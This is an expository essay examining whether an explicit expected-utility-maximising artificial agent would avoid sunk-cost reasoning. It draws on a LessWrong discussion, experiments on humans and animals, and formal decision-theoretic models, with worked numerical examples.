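# Whether an artificial agent that maximises utility would be free of sunk-cost reasoning

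## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no available choice can recover. People often let such spending influence what they do next. *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind* (Howard, Sehl and colleagues, 2024) describes a question that the psychologists Arkes and Blumer used in 1985. You have cooked two identical frozen dinners, one more expensive than the other, and you must eat one and throw the other away. People tend to say they would eat the more expensive one, although the money is gone whichever they choose.

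The sunk-cost effect is a greater tendency to continue because of past spending when future prospects are equal. Suppose two managers run the same project, with the same remaining costs and the same odds of success, but one has already spent a million on it and the other inherited the work for free. If the first manager is more likely to continue, that is the sunk-cost effect. A manager who continues because the project is nearly finished isn't showing the effect, since a nearly finished project usually has better prospects than one just begun.

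The usual case for calling the effect a mistake rests on expected utility. Utility is a number that stands for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Suppose a company has spent 80,000 dollars on a piece of software. Finishing it would cost another 30,000 and give an even chance of earning 100,000. If utility is simply money, finishing is worth 0.5 × 100,000 − 30,000 = 20,000 dollars. This is its forward-looking value, the expected benefits minus the expected costs still to come. If the same team could earn 25,000 elsewhere, the company should drop the software. Subtracting the 80,000 already spent from both options gives −60,000 and −55,000. The gap is still 5,000, so the past spending can't change which option is better.

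One might easily conclude from this that a machine built to do this calculation would be free of sunk-cost reasoning.

### An exchange on LessWrong

A short version of that thought appears in the comments under *Some potential dangers of rationality training*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. The post itself is about people. It starts from a 1988 paper in which Taylor and Brown argued that several kinds of irrationality benefit the people who have them; overconfidence, for example, raises motivation. The post suggests that the sunk-cost habit may be useful in the same way, because someone without it might drop each project as soon as a better one came along and accumulate unfinished work.

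One commenter replied that brains have no explicit utility function and so rely on "hacked on solutions". In the commenter's view, people have a built-in tendency to get bored, which pulls them off tasks, and the sunk-cost habit keeps them from giving up too early. An AI would not need that habit, the commenter argued, because it would calculate the expected value of each thing it could be doing, and an understanding of diminishing returns would deal with boredom.

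The commenter's argument, if it works, shows that sunk-cost reasoning is unnecessary for an agent that computes expected value well. To conclude that the agent would lack the habit, we must also assume that it has only the features it needs. That assumption is plausible for a program someone writes from scratch, but much less obvious for a system that acquires its behaviour in some other way.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who was then working on a long piece about sunk costs, noted that some literature defends sunk-cost reasoning by pointing to the learning that people lose when they switch. He planned to include the example of a simple AI that avoids the fallacy "by constantly switching tasks" and, by implication, never finishes anything. A reader asked why an AI would have the fallacy at all, and whether Gwern was anthropomorphising. Someone else pointed out that the reader had the example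 backwards, since it illustrates what an AI without the fallacy might be like.

Another comment claimed that an AI would act optimally "simply by maximising expected utility", and supported this with a short calculation about two paid tasks, in which comparing future hourly pay is enough to keep the agent on the task it has partly done. The reply is probably Gwern's too, since its writer mentions "one of my points". He granted that honouring sunk costs is a fallacy in many simple, fully specified models, and that a longer horizon, more computing power or more data can rescue any simple AI. But he objected that the word "simply" hides a great deal of complexity and intelligence, and he doubted that the simple models correspond to the real world.

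A commenter in the thread objected that the two-task sum leaves out what the agent might learn from a task, which could be worth far more than the pay. The reply was that this "comes under expected utility", which is correct. But if anything that turns out to matter can be added to the utilities or probabilities afterwards, then "an expected utility maximiser makes no sunk-cost errors" is true by definition, and we learn very little from it about any particular machine with particular estimates and limited time to produce them. The claim has content only if it is about an agent that someone could build.

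Another commenter had noticed that project managers first learn to make more accurate predictions, and only later learn not to let sunk costs keep a failing project alive. He thought that order was right, because a person who has learned to ignore sunk costs but is still bad at estimating utilities might cancel everything. The same worry applies to a machine, which benefits from ignoring sunk costs only to the extent that its forecasts are accurate.

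Nobody in the thread cites an experiment on a machine. The dispute is theoretical, and its value is that both sides state their case plainly.

### Explicit and implicit utility functions, heuristics and biases

An explicit utility maximiser is an agent that represents a utility function and chooses the action it calculates to have the highest expected utility, though that calculation may be wrong. For example, a program that scores each delivery route by time and fuel, then takes the route with the best expected score, is an explicit maximiser even if its traffic forecasts are very inaccurate.

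An implicit utility function is one that an observer ascribes to an agent based on its behaviour, but that the agent does not itself represent. An economist might write down a function that fits everything a shopper buys, though nothing in the shopper's head looks like it. The commenter who said that brains lack an explicit utility function may well be right, but an observer could still describe a person as maximising an implicit one. With enough freedom in choosing the function, the observer could even fit one to a person who eats the more expensive dinner, by including a distaste for waste. The claim about AI therefore needs the word "explicit" to distinguish machines from people.

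A heuristic is a quick rule used in place of a full calculation, and it is right often enough to be useful. A bias is a systematic deviation from the answer the full calculation would give. A heuristic can produce a bias. For example, "finish what you started" saves a person from deciding every morning whether to go on writing a thesis, but it also keeps some people working on theses they ought to abandon. In the LessWrong thread, the commenter who spoke of hacks grouped heuristics with biases and said that they are "not overall good things". That may be true of biases, but whether heuristics are good depends on how much work the full calculation takes and who has to do it.

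That cost does not vanish for an explicit maximiser. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz treats calculation as one more option: an agent can go left, go right, or first work out the expected utility of each and then take whichever comes out on top. If the working-out costs anything, taking that same option directly has a higher expected utility than taking it at the end of a calculation. (The agent may of course not know which option that is until it has done the sum.)

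### Motive, behaviour and error

"Would such an agent be free of sunk-cost reasoning?" can mean at least three things.

- **Motive.** Would the agent have anything like the human reluctance to see past spending go to waste?
- **Behaviour.** Would it continue more often after it had spent more?
- **Error.** When it did continue, would it be doing worse by its own utility function than it could have done?

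The answers can differ, since a person can feel the pull of past spending and stop anyway. An agent with no feelings about waste can still persist more with projects on which it has spent more, because the spending produced progress or useful information. By the definition above, this is not the sunk-cost effect, since the prospects are no longer equal. But an observer who records only how much an agent spent and whether it continued cannot distinguish this behaviour from the effect. Showing that a machine has the effect therefore requires holding the prospects fixed, or at least measuring them.

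Whether continuing is an error depends first on how the agent uses the past. In the discussion under *Escaping your past*, another LessWrong post, a commenter gives the example of choosing a supplier. Money already spent with vendor A has no bearing on what it would now cost to use vendor A rather than vendor B. But if vendor A has botched every order so far, that history is a good reason to expect another botched order. The fallacy, according to the same discussion, is to count past spending on a plan as a benefit of the plan. Remembering the spending to predict what comes next is ordinary induction, and an agent that discarded its records to avoid sunk-cost reasoning would also be making a mistake.

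The answer also depends on whether one is judging a single choice or a rule for making many choices. The comments under *Some potential dangers of rationality training* give an example in which an agent plays two types of game against Omega, a very powerful being used in LessWrong thought experiments. Type A games pay enormous sums, type B games pay modest ones, and the two come up about equally often. Omega has arranged the games so that an agent wins at A if and only if it runs an algorithm that loses at B. Anyone who sees the agent play only B will think it foolish, though it is doing as well as it can across both types.

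The commenter's opponent replied that the agent looks perfectly rational once one considers the game it is winning, and that algorithms that take the best step at each point are not always the best overall. By the end the two hardly disagreed, since both accepted that the best overall policy may include moves that look bad individually. If a habit of finishing things is like that, an agent that continues with a poor project may lose on that project but gain across all its projects.

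This is possible, but one commenter in the thread gave a good reason not to accept it too quickly. He called the story about abandoned projects a "fake justification". Almost any habit has some good consequences, so pointing to them does not show that the habit is better than the alternatives. Evolution selected habits by different criteria and in a different environment, so he thought it would be an amazing coincidence if one of them were the best available by a person's own criteria today.

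He is right that something can be beneficial without being optimal. But his argument does not show that an agent with a given amount of time, memory and computing power could achieve a better alternative, which is the harder part of the problem for a designed agent.

### The human baseline, and what people expect of robots

The evidence that humans have the sunk-cost effect is less solid than the people in the LessWrong thread assume. According to Howard and colleagues, most investigations have asked participants to predict what they would do in an imagined situation. In one well-known example, people are more likely to say they would drive through a terrible storm to a basketball game if they imagine having paid 200 dollars for the ticket than if they imagine having got it free. Researchers have also found the effect with behavioural measures, and a 2015 meta-analysis by Roth and colleagues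 covers that work. But Howard and colleagues also note that Friedman and colleagues (2007) regarded the effect as unreliable when people make real decisions, and that Negrini and colleagues (2022) reported that it is sometimes reversed. A comparison between a machine and "the human bias" therefore depends on which humans are meant and whether they had anything at stake.

The word also covers two different situations. In a utilisation case, like that of the frozen dinners, a person already has two things and must choose which to use. In a progress case, a person must decide whether to put more into a goal they have not yet reached. The claim about AI agents mostly concerns progress cases, particularly escalation of commitment, which means putting more resources into a course of action after evidence that it is failing.

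There are two main kinds of explanation for why people honour sunk costs. One, associated with the psychologists Arkes and Ayton, holds that people learn a sensible rule against waste and stretch it too far, until they believe that honouring a sunk cost avoids wasting it. The other holds that people carry on to escape negative emotions, such as the regret or frustration of giving up. An agent without emotions could not have the second motive, but a designer could write down a rule against waste, or a system could learn one.

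Howard and colleagues studied which kinds of agent people expect to show the sunk-cost effect. They did not test any machine. In their first experiment, 90 American adults recruited online read about a character called Pax, who has collected two identical-looking rocks, one easy to get and one hard to get, and can keep only one. Participants rated which rock Pax would keep if Pax were an adult, a six-year-old child, a crawling baby, an elephant, a raccoon, a chicken or a robot. A preference for the hard-to-get rock counted as the sunk-cost effect.

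Participants expected the sunk-cost effect in the adult, the child and the robot, and most strongly in the adult. They expected it in the robot although they firmly denied that a robot could feel regret or frustration, which suggests that people can expect the effect in a machine without attributing these feelings to it. Across agents, the expectation correlated with beliefs that the agent can see actions as wasteful (an average correlation of 0.46) and as regrettable (0.44), and more weakly with a belief that it can feel frustration (0.32).

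A second experiment, with 220 participants, did not replicate the result for robots. One group answered the same question and expected the effect in the adult but not in the robot. Another group read a version in which Pax has just seen the two rocks but has not fetched either, so the costs lie in the future. These participants thought the robot less likely to go for the easy rock than a baby, a chicken or a child, contrary to the popular picture of a robot as a tireless minimiser of costs.

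Three supplementary experiments did not make the matter clearer. In one, participants again expected the effect in robots. In the other two, each participant judged a single kind of agent instead of the whole list, and the results conflicted. Participants in one thought robots as likely as adults and children to honour sunk costs, while those in the other thought chickens more likely to do so than robots. Howard and colleagues attribute some of this to problems of method. They add that all their experiments used utilisation cases, and that people might answer quite differently about an agent deciding whether to keep pursuing a goal.

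## Whether human biases are patches on a hidden utility function

The LessWrong commenter who described human habits as "hacked on solutions" was summarising an argument about evolution. It goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection preserves behaviours that helped an animal's ancestors to reproduce. It does not give the animal a representation of that goal, or of any other single goal.
2. Each behaviour fixes some failure that came up often in the ancestral environment.
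3. In a different environment, the same behaviour can do harm.
4. An agent that represents its goal and calculates how to reach it does not need the fixes, so a designer can leave them out.

Gwern eventually published the long piece he mentioned in the thread as *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*. It quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides on the opening premise: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers."

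Digger wasps, for example, sometimes fight over a store of food. Dawkins and Brockmann (1980) found that a wasp fights harder the more of the food it brought itself, regardless of the total. Arkes and Ayton suggest that this apparent sunk-cost reasoning arises because the wasp cannot count the total and registers only its own contribution. That contribution is a decent guide to what the wasp stands to lose, except when another wasp collected most of the food.

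The weakest premise is that each habit fixes something. *The Evolutionary Logic of Honoring Sunk Costs* (2013) argues that such a wasteful habit would probably not have survived evolution unless it once improved fitness. But a habit can be a by-product of something useful and have no function of its own. Even if the habit does fix a failure, a designed agent can do without the habit only if it doesn't have the same failure, so it matters what the failure is.

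### What the habit might be correcting

The commenter suggested that sunk-cost reasoning counteracts boredom. Gwern similarly suggests that it counteracts people's excessive optimism about projects they have not started. He reports anecdotes of people with the opposite of the sunk-cost problem, who overrate the alternatives and forget how little work remains on what they are doing. Some buy things they don't value to commit themselves. These anecdotes fit the idea that sunk-cost reasoning offsets another bias, but they hardly show that it evolved to do so.

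A designed agent need not get bored, although a designer who rewards it for novelty to make it explore would create something like boredom. Over-optimism is harder to exclude, because an agent that always picks the option with the highest estimate will tend to pick options it has overrated if its estimates contain errors.

Economists have worked out in more detail how concern for sunk costs might compensate for another flaw, present bias, which is the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. For example, someone plans on Sunday to exercise on Monday, then puts it off when Monday comes. Economists often model this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value drops steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested in 1993 that people could use their concern for sunk costs to resist such temptations, and that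 we might be unwise to take a pill that removed it. *Sunk Cost as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Hong and Zhao, 2015) presents a model in which this concern, which Nozick took as given, arises by itself.

The model has three dates. At the first, a person who has already started a project learns its chance of success, θ, and can take some costly action that has no effect on the project. Hong and Zhao's examples include a gangster's painful tattoo and a lover's letters. At the second date the person remembers the action but has forgotten θ, and must decide whether to pay a further cost k to continue. At the third date a successful project pays V. If β is the weight that the person gives to everything later than today, with β below 1, then a person who remembered θ would continue at the second date only if

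$$\beta\theta V \ge k,$$

whereas at the first date, when both k and V lie in the future, the same person would want to continue whenever θV ≥ k. Between those two limits the person gives up on projects that they earlier wanted to finish.

Suppose V is 100, β is 0.5, and k is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. A strong project has θ = 0.8 and a weak one has θ = 0.4. In advance, the person wants to finish the strong project at any cost up to 80 and the weak one at any cost up to 40. When the time comes, present bias cuts these limits to 40 and 20.

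The person at the first date would therefore like their later self to believe that the project is strong, even if it is weak, because that belief would raise the limit on a weak project from 20 to 40. This makes a mere note saying "the project is strong" worthless. A costly action can do better. Fooling the later self about a weak project is worth

$$0.5\int_{20}^{40}\frac{40-k}{100}\,dk = 1,$$

while convincing the later self about a strong project is worth 5, by the same sum with 80 in place of 40. Hong and Zhao assume that the action is less costly for someone with better prospects. So an action that would cost the owner of a weak project 1 is not worth faking, and the owner of a strong project gladly takes it. The later self sees the tattoo, infers that the project is strong, and continues with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2. When Hong and Zhao allow a continuous range of values for θ,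 the chance of continuing rises steadily with the amount spent.

When β equals 1, nobody in the model spends anything on such signals, because the two selves want the same thing. The earlier one can tell the truth and the later one can believe it. The same is true of a designed agent that discounts consistently and keeps honest records. The later self in the model treats the old expense as evidence about the project, not as something it is reluctant to waste.

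*Sunk Cost as a Self-Management Device*, the published version of the model, adds another role for sunk costs: when present bias is mild, they help a person's successive selves coordinate. It also reports a laboratory experiment whose results are consistent with the theory. This is some evidence that people can use sunk costs in this way, but it doesn't show why humans have the habit. Sunk costs can also work against self-control. Hong and Zhao mention all-you-can-eat buffets, where wanting to get one's money's worth adds to the temptation to overeat. Zhang, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Sunk Cost Effect, Self-Control, and Contract Design*, find a similar trade-off in a model of health club and online course customers. Regret about wasted payments helps these customers keep going, but it also leaves them less free to change their plans.

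Höffler (2005), in *Why humans care about sunk costs while animals don't*, proposes that sunk-cost reasoning speeds up learning. In his model, an agent makes a first choice, learns something about the state of the world, and then either adjusts or sticks with that choice. Sticking lowers the payoff, but it acts as "self-punishment" and so eliminates bad first choices sooner. Suppose the share of each first choice in a population grows in proportion to its payoff, and the good choice pays 10. If those who chose badly adjust and get 8, their number relative to those who chose well shrinks by a fifth each round. If they stick and get 2, it shrinks by four fifths.

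Höffler finds that in biological evolution, sunk-cost reasoning makes the population smaller at every point in time, so animals never benefit. Risk-averse humans can benefit if a wrong first choice occasionally turns out very badly. Gwern describes the problem a little differently, as the difficulty of learning what an option is worth if one keeps abandoning it before completion. A program that learns only from the payoffs it receives could have either problem. But its designer can solve the one in Höffler's model by making the program adjust more strongly after a bad result, without making the result itself worse.

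Arkes and Ayton's account, in which people overextend a sensible rule against waste, gives sunk-cost reasoning no function. Their 1999 paper, which Gwern quotes at length, supports this by arguing that animals and young children don't reason this way. One of its main examples is an experiment by Maestripieri and Alleva (1991), who measured how aggressively mother mice defended their litters against a male intruder on the eighth day of lactation. Some mothers had raised four pups from birth and some had raised eight. Others had raised eight, but the experimenters removed four a few hours before the test. (In a control group, they removed four pups and returned them after ten minutes.) If past investment mattered, the mothers who had raised eight and now had four should have fought harder than those who had only ever had four. They did not, but mothers with eight pups at the time of the test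 fought harder than mothers with four.

This test is well designed because it separates past investment from what the mother stands to lose. The evidence on children is weaker. Gwern cites Klaczynski and Cottrell (2004), who found that correct answers to sunk-cost questions rose with age, from 16% in the youngest group to 37% in adults. Gwern also cites other work in which people over 60 did better than students. If people learned the mistake by overextending a rule, one would expect older people to do worse.

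Later experiments also cast doubt on the contrast with animals. Scientific American describes a study in which rats, mice and humans waited for rewards, which in the human version were videos. All three species were slower to give up on a reward they had already spent time waiting for. According to Sweis, one of the researchers, time spent after accepting an offer had this effect, but time spent deciding whether to accept it did not. A general dislike of waste should apply to both. So the "don't waste" rule is at best part of the explanation, and an agent could have the habit without learning such a rule. The result is also a problem for Höffler's theory, which tries to explain why only humans have the habit.

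### Removing one patch at a time

Suppose sunk-cost reasoning does offset another failure. An agent takes on projects that each need four weeks of work and pay 100 at the end. A new project appears every week, and the agent overestimates the payoff of any project it has not started by 50%. After a week's work, finishing its current project would earn it 100 for three more weeks, or about 33 a week. A new project would earn it 25 a week, but the agent estimates 37.5 and switches. A week later it is in the same position, so it never finishes anything and earns nothing.

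With a sunk-cost bonus of 5 for each week already worked, the current project scores about 38, so the agent stays and earns 100 every four weeks. The bonus is irrational, but removing it would reduce the agent's income to zero.

Removing the optimism but keeping the bonus also leads the agent to make mistakes. If an unusually good project appears that is worth 144 over four weeks, or 36 a week, the agent should switch, because staying would yield 100 over the same period plus a week's progress on an ordinary project. But with accurate estimates and the bonus, the agent values staying at 38 a week and switching at 36, so it stays. The best agent has neither fault, but an agent with both can do better than an agent with only one.

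It may be hard to know which faults offset each other. Gwern mentions a bank that tried to stop its loan officers from honouring sunk costs. Some of them evaded the new rules, but the bank still seems to have benefited, so a partial correction isn't always a mistake. Building an agent from scratch is easier than repairing a human, because the designer can leave out both faults. But the designer has to check that the agent's estimates are sound before taking credit for leaving out the bonus.

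### A bias or a taste for finishing things

The argument so far assumes that we know what people want and that sunk-cost reasoning interferes with it. But if evolution gave people a collection of behaviours and no represented goal, it is unclear what makes one behaviour a bias and another a value.

*Terminal Bias*, a LessWrong post, tries out a test in which a disposition is a bias if we know how we came to have it and know a better way of doing the same job. The post applies this to risk aversion, which it describes as a shortcut that saves computation against clever opponents. But love and friendship also have evolutionary histories and might have more efficient replacements, and the writer does not want to give them up. The post settles on a continuum, in which a disposition is more like a bias the more it sabotages a person's other values. A commenter replied that love had sabotaged their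 career and that they did not regret it.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the agent does in every situation, and it contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an agent whose policy is π if p(R) = π.

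Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the policy.

Suppose a manager would lose 5 by continuing a project rather than stopping it. She stops if she inherited the project but continues if she paid for it herself. On one reading, she wants only money, but her planner adds 10 to the score of anything she has paid for, a bias that costs her 5. On another reading, she also values finishing what she has paid for at 10, and her planner picks the action with the highest reward. Continuing is then worth 10 − 5 = 5 more to her than stopping, so she has made no mistake.

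Watching her in more situations doesn't show which reading is right. If someone offers her money to stop, both readings predict that she will accept any amount above 5 and refuse anything less. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so more watching would add nothing. But the choice of reading matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help her, because cancelling the project does her a favour on the first reading and takes away something she values on the second.

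One might hope that a preference for simple explanations would pick out the right reading. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. The two readings of the manager come out about equally long, since they contain the same bonus of 10 in different places. But the general result is worse than a tie. Some of the simplest compatible pairs are absurd:

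- The manager wants nothing, and her planner outputs her behaviour regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and she fails every time.

The absurd pairs are short because any pair compatible with the policy must already contain enough information to generate it, and turning the policy into an absurd pair takes only a few more lines of code. Every sensible pair also has a counterpart of nearly the same length, in which the agent wants the opposite of everything and its planner reverses those wants before choosing actions.

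The result depends on a reasonable choice of programming language and holds only up to a constant, which in a case as small as the manager's could be larger than the whole description. It has more force for something as complicated as a human being. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture, without proving it, that a sensible account of a human must be more complex than the absurd ones, partly because it has to specify how strong each bias is and partly because people disagree about what is rational.

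People may still have preferences, but separating them from biases requires what Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions, which observation cannot supply. For example, one might assume that a choice is a bias if the manager regrets it after someone explains the sunk-cost argument to her. People share many such assumptions, which is why they often agree about who is being irrational, but they don't always agree about sunk costs. Doody (2020), in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, argues that nearly everyone wants to be able to tell a flattering story about their own past, and that honouring a sunk cost sometimes makes the story easier to tell. If that desire is real, acting on it is not automatically a mistake.

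An evolutionary version of the patch argument might try to avoid the problem by treating each bias as the best use of limited computation in the ancestral environment. Mindermann and Armstrong reply that this seems extremely difficult to carry out, and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

An explicit utility maximiser has an advantage here because its designer can look up the utility function. If the function contains no term for finishing things, continuing at a known loss of 5 is an error. The designer can therefore identify the error, which may not be possible with a person, but identifying it does not by itself prevent it.

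### How much harm the habit does

Gwern finds little sign that individuals more prone to sunk-cost reasoning have worse lives, though one would expect them to if the habit were simply a defect. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2007) compared people's answers to sunk-cost questions with a 34-item index of bad outcomes, such as going bankrupt, missing a flight or bouncing a cheque. After controlling for decision-making style, they found a correlation of 0.13, which corresponds to less than 2% of the variation. In two African studies of insecticide-treated bed nets, families who had paid for a net used it about as much as families who had got one free. In one of these studies, the households did honour sunk costs when answering hypothetical questions.

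Gwern thinks large organisations should be considered separately. The Concorde airliner is the standard example of a sunk-cost disaster, but he argues that the politicians and officials who kept the project going were serving their own interests at each point. If he is right, Concorde is evidence about incentives within governments and very weak evidence of a flaw in the human brain.

The correlation of 0.13 is weaker evidence that sunk-cost reasoning is harmless than it looks. Gwern says the sunk-cost questions had such low internal consistency that they were almost useless. In another study he cites, children's answers to two sunk-cost questions correlated at only 0.17. A test this noisy cannot correlate strongly with anything, so the correlation would be small even if sunk-cost reasoning did considerable damage. Gwern's review supports the claim that nobody has demonstrated much harm to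 individuals, but it does not establish that there is little harm.

The meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, seem at first to contradict him. Wang and Keil (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Sunk Cost Effect on Project Escalation*, combined 20 experiments and found a large effect, stronger for information technology projects than for others. The results varied more between experiments than chance differences between participants could explain. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, reviewed 98 effect sizes and attributed part of the confusion in the field to researchers not separating utilisation cases from progress cases.

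But these analyses measure whether past spending changes what people choose, while Gwern is asking whether people end up worse off. A habit can strongly affect choices in an experiment but have little effect on a person's life, because the stakes are usually low or because something else compensates. Even in the theatre-ticket study by Arkes and Blumer, people who had paid full price went to more plays only in the first half of the season. The human evidence therefore neither refutes nor does much to confirm the idea that the habit offsets another failure.

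Gwern concludes that the underlying fault is thoughtlessness. He cites several studies in which people largely stopped honouring sunk costs once someone spelled out the costs of continuing or set an explicit budget. On this view, people persist with a project more because they fail to evaluate it at all than because their past spending makes them overvalue it. That would support the claim about AI, since an explicit maximiser is built to evaluate its options. The waiting experiments on rats, mice and humans are harder to explain this way, because thoughtlessness alone would not explain why only the time spent after accepting an offer counted, and not the time spent deciding.

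## What maximising expected utility does and does not rule out

The claim that a utility maximiser ignores sunk costs has a short proof, which generalises the software example. Let $x$ be everything an agent has already paid or earned on a project, and let $y$ be what it will pay or earn from now on. Suppose that its utility is the sum of a part that depends only on the past and a part that depends only on the future, $U = u(x) + v(y)$. The expected utility of an option $a$ is then

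$$EU(a) = \sum_y P(y \mid a)\,[u(x) + v(y)] = u(x) + \sum_y P(y \mid a)\,v(y),$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. The term $u(x)$ is the same number for every option, so it cancels when the agent compares two of them. Steele (1996), replying to Nozick, reaches the same conclusion from the economist's idea of opportunity cost. The cost of an action is what one gives up by taking it, so only avoidable costs should count, and avoidable costs all lie in the future.

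The proof assumes that utility is additive, so what happened before doesn't change how much the agent values what happens next. It also assumes that the probabilities don't depend on $x$, which is false if the amount spent is evidence about how the project will go.

A less obvious assumption is that the description of the present is complete. A chess program can usually judge a position from the board without knowing how the players reached it. But a player who has moved the king can no longer castle, and a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. The program therefore has to store some facts about the past along with the board. For a project, the equivalent facts include how much work remains, how much money is left and the contract's cancellation fee.

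Doody gives an example in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*. You bought an opera ticket for 100 dollars and still want to go. Without the ticket, you would stay at home rather than pay 1,000 dollars at the door. Your choice depends on having a ticket, although it seems to depend on past spending. The right test for sunk-cost reasoning is whether you would choose differently if you started afresh now with the same options, including the ticket. The separability axiom in decision theory requires you to choose the same way in both cases. An agent that satisfies all the assumptions of the proof also satisfies this axiom.

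Ignoring sunk costs sometimes means carrying on with a project. Suppose someone buys a house for 200,000 dollars, planning to spend 50,000 on renovations, and then the market falls. The house would now sell for 220,000 renovated or 150,000 as it stands. Renovating would bring the total cost to 250,000, more than the house would sell for. Doody cites experiments by Heath (1995) in which people tended to abandon projects for this kind of reason. But an agent that ignored the purchase price would renovate, because it would have 170,000 left after paying for the renovations, compared with 150,000 from selling immediately.

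### The two paid tasks

The calculation in the LessWrong thread concerned a task A that takes five hours and pays 200 dollars. After two hours' work, the agent discovers a task B that takes five hours and pays 300. The commenter compared 200 dollars for the remaining three hours, about 67 an hour, with 60 an hour for task B, and concluded that the agent should stay. (The commenter also wrote that the wage for continuing falls as one puts work into a task. In this example it rises, from 40 dollars an hour at the start to 67.)

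This comparison leaves out what the agent does in the two hours after it finishes task A. Suppose it must take task B now or lose it, and switching means losing task A. If each spare hour would earn $w$ dollars, then over the next five hours, finishing A earns $200 + 2w$ dollars and switching to B earns 300. Finishing A is better only if $w$ is more than 50. If the agent has nothing else to do, choosing A for its higher hourly rate earns it 100 dollars less than switching to B.

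The hourly comparison does give the right order if the second task will still be available after the first. The agent then earns 500 dollars in eight hours either way, and the order affects only how soon the money arrives. If the agent starts with A, it waits three hours for 200 dollars and eight hours for 300, which is 3,000 dollar-hours. If it starts with B, it waits five hours for 300 dollars and eight hours for 200, which is 3,100.

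The two hours already worked affect these calculations only by reducing the hours that remain to three. An agent can therefore be free of sunk-cost reasoning and still make the wrong choice because it compared the wrong possible futures.

### When the remaining wealth matters

Additivity fails for many ordinary utility functions. Suppose an agent's utility is the logarithm of its total wealth, so that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to it. Someone offers it an even chance of winning 30 or losing 20. With a wealth of 100, the agent compares

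$$\tfrac12\ln 130 + \tfrac12\ln 80 = \tfrac12\ln 10{,}400 \quad\text{with}\quad \ln 100 = \tfrac12\ln 10{,}000,$$

and accepts. With a wealth of 40, the corresponding numbers inside the logarithms are 70 × 20 = 1,400 and 40 × 40 = 1,600, so it refuses. The agent changes its mind at a wealth of 60.

An agent that started with 100 and has spent 60 on a project will therefore refuse a gamble that it would have taken at the start. But an agent that never had more than 40 would refuse it too. Past spending affects the choice only by changing how much the agent has left, so given its current wealth, the rest of its history makes no difference. The spending also makes this agent more cautious, whereas the sunk-cost effect would make it more likely to continue the project.

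An agent can show the sunk-cost effect if it measures gains and losses from where the project began. Prospect theory, a psychological theory of choice under risk, explains the effect this way. In that theory, a second loss of the same size hurts less than the first, so people who are already losing become more willing to gamble.

An agent can show the sunk-cost effect while correctly maximising its expected utility. Suppose it values a total loss of $z$ at $-\sqrt z$ and a total gain of $z$ at $\sqrt z$. It can pay 10 for an 8% chance of receiving 110, a bet that loses 1.20 on average. With no earlier gains or losses, it values this bet at about −2.1 and refuses. If it has already lost 100, it values stopping at −10 and the bet at 0.92 × (−√110) ≈ −9.6, because winning would bring it back to zero, so it bets.

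Doody objects that prospect theory doesn't explain why people honour sunk costs, because it doesn't explain why sure losses are so painful. Doody also objects that the theory doesn't cover cases in which continuing is a sure loss too, such as sitting through an opera one would rather miss. Even if both objections are right, someone could still build the agent described in the example.

### A utility function that charges for quitting

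A designer can also put past spending directly into the utility function. In *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues (2021) model a project as a network of stages. At each stage the agent either stops or pays a cost to move to a stage determined by chance, and it receives a reward if it reaches the goal. The agent behaves as if quitting cost $\lambda C$, where $C$ is the sum it has already spent and $\lambda \geq 0$. It continues if the expected payoff from continuing is at least $-\lambda C$.

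Suppose an agent has spent 20 and must pay another 10 to collect a certain reward of 8. Continuing loses another 2. Quitting loses no more money, but the agent scores it as $-20\lambda$, so it continues if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.1. If it had spent only 5, it would continue only if $\lambda$ exceeded 0.4. The future costs and rewards are the same in both cases, so this is the sunk-cost effect as defined earlier.

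Yet such an agent can be an explicit utility maximiser whose utility is the money still to come, minus $\lambda C$ if it quits. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the penalty as a bias because they judge the agents by money alone. If a designer wrote the same penalty into the utility function, continuing would not be an error by the agent's own standard. As with the manager who paid for her own project, an observer could not tell from behaviour whether the penalty was a bias or part of the agent's utility function.

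The damage the penalty does depends on whether the agent foresees it. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a slot machine that pays 10 dollars with probability 1/3. A round normally costs 4 dollars, but the casino offers the first one for 3. The first round gains 33 cents on average (10/3 − 3 dollars) and the second loses 67 cents, so an agent without sunk-cost bias plays once and stops.

A "naive" agent with $\lambda = 1/3$ expects to do the same. But if it loses the first round, quitting seems to cost it a dollar, which is worse than the expected loss of 67 cents from playing again. So it plays again, and overall it loses about 11 cents on average.

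That loss is small, but it can become enormous in a longer project. The proof uses a series of hopeless stages, each costing exactly as much as quitting seems to cost at that point. The agent always believes that it will complete one more stage and then quit. Each stage multiplies the total spent by $1 + \lambda$, so with $\lambda = 1/3$, ten stages multiply it by about 18.

A "sophisticated" agent has the same bias but predicts its own later choices. It foresees that losing the first round would lead it to play the second, so it doesn't play at all. It avoids an expected loss but gives up the 33 cents the unbiased agent expects to make. In general, the sophisticated agent's expected payoff falls short of the best possible by at most $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the reward, or a quarter when $\lambda = 1/3$.

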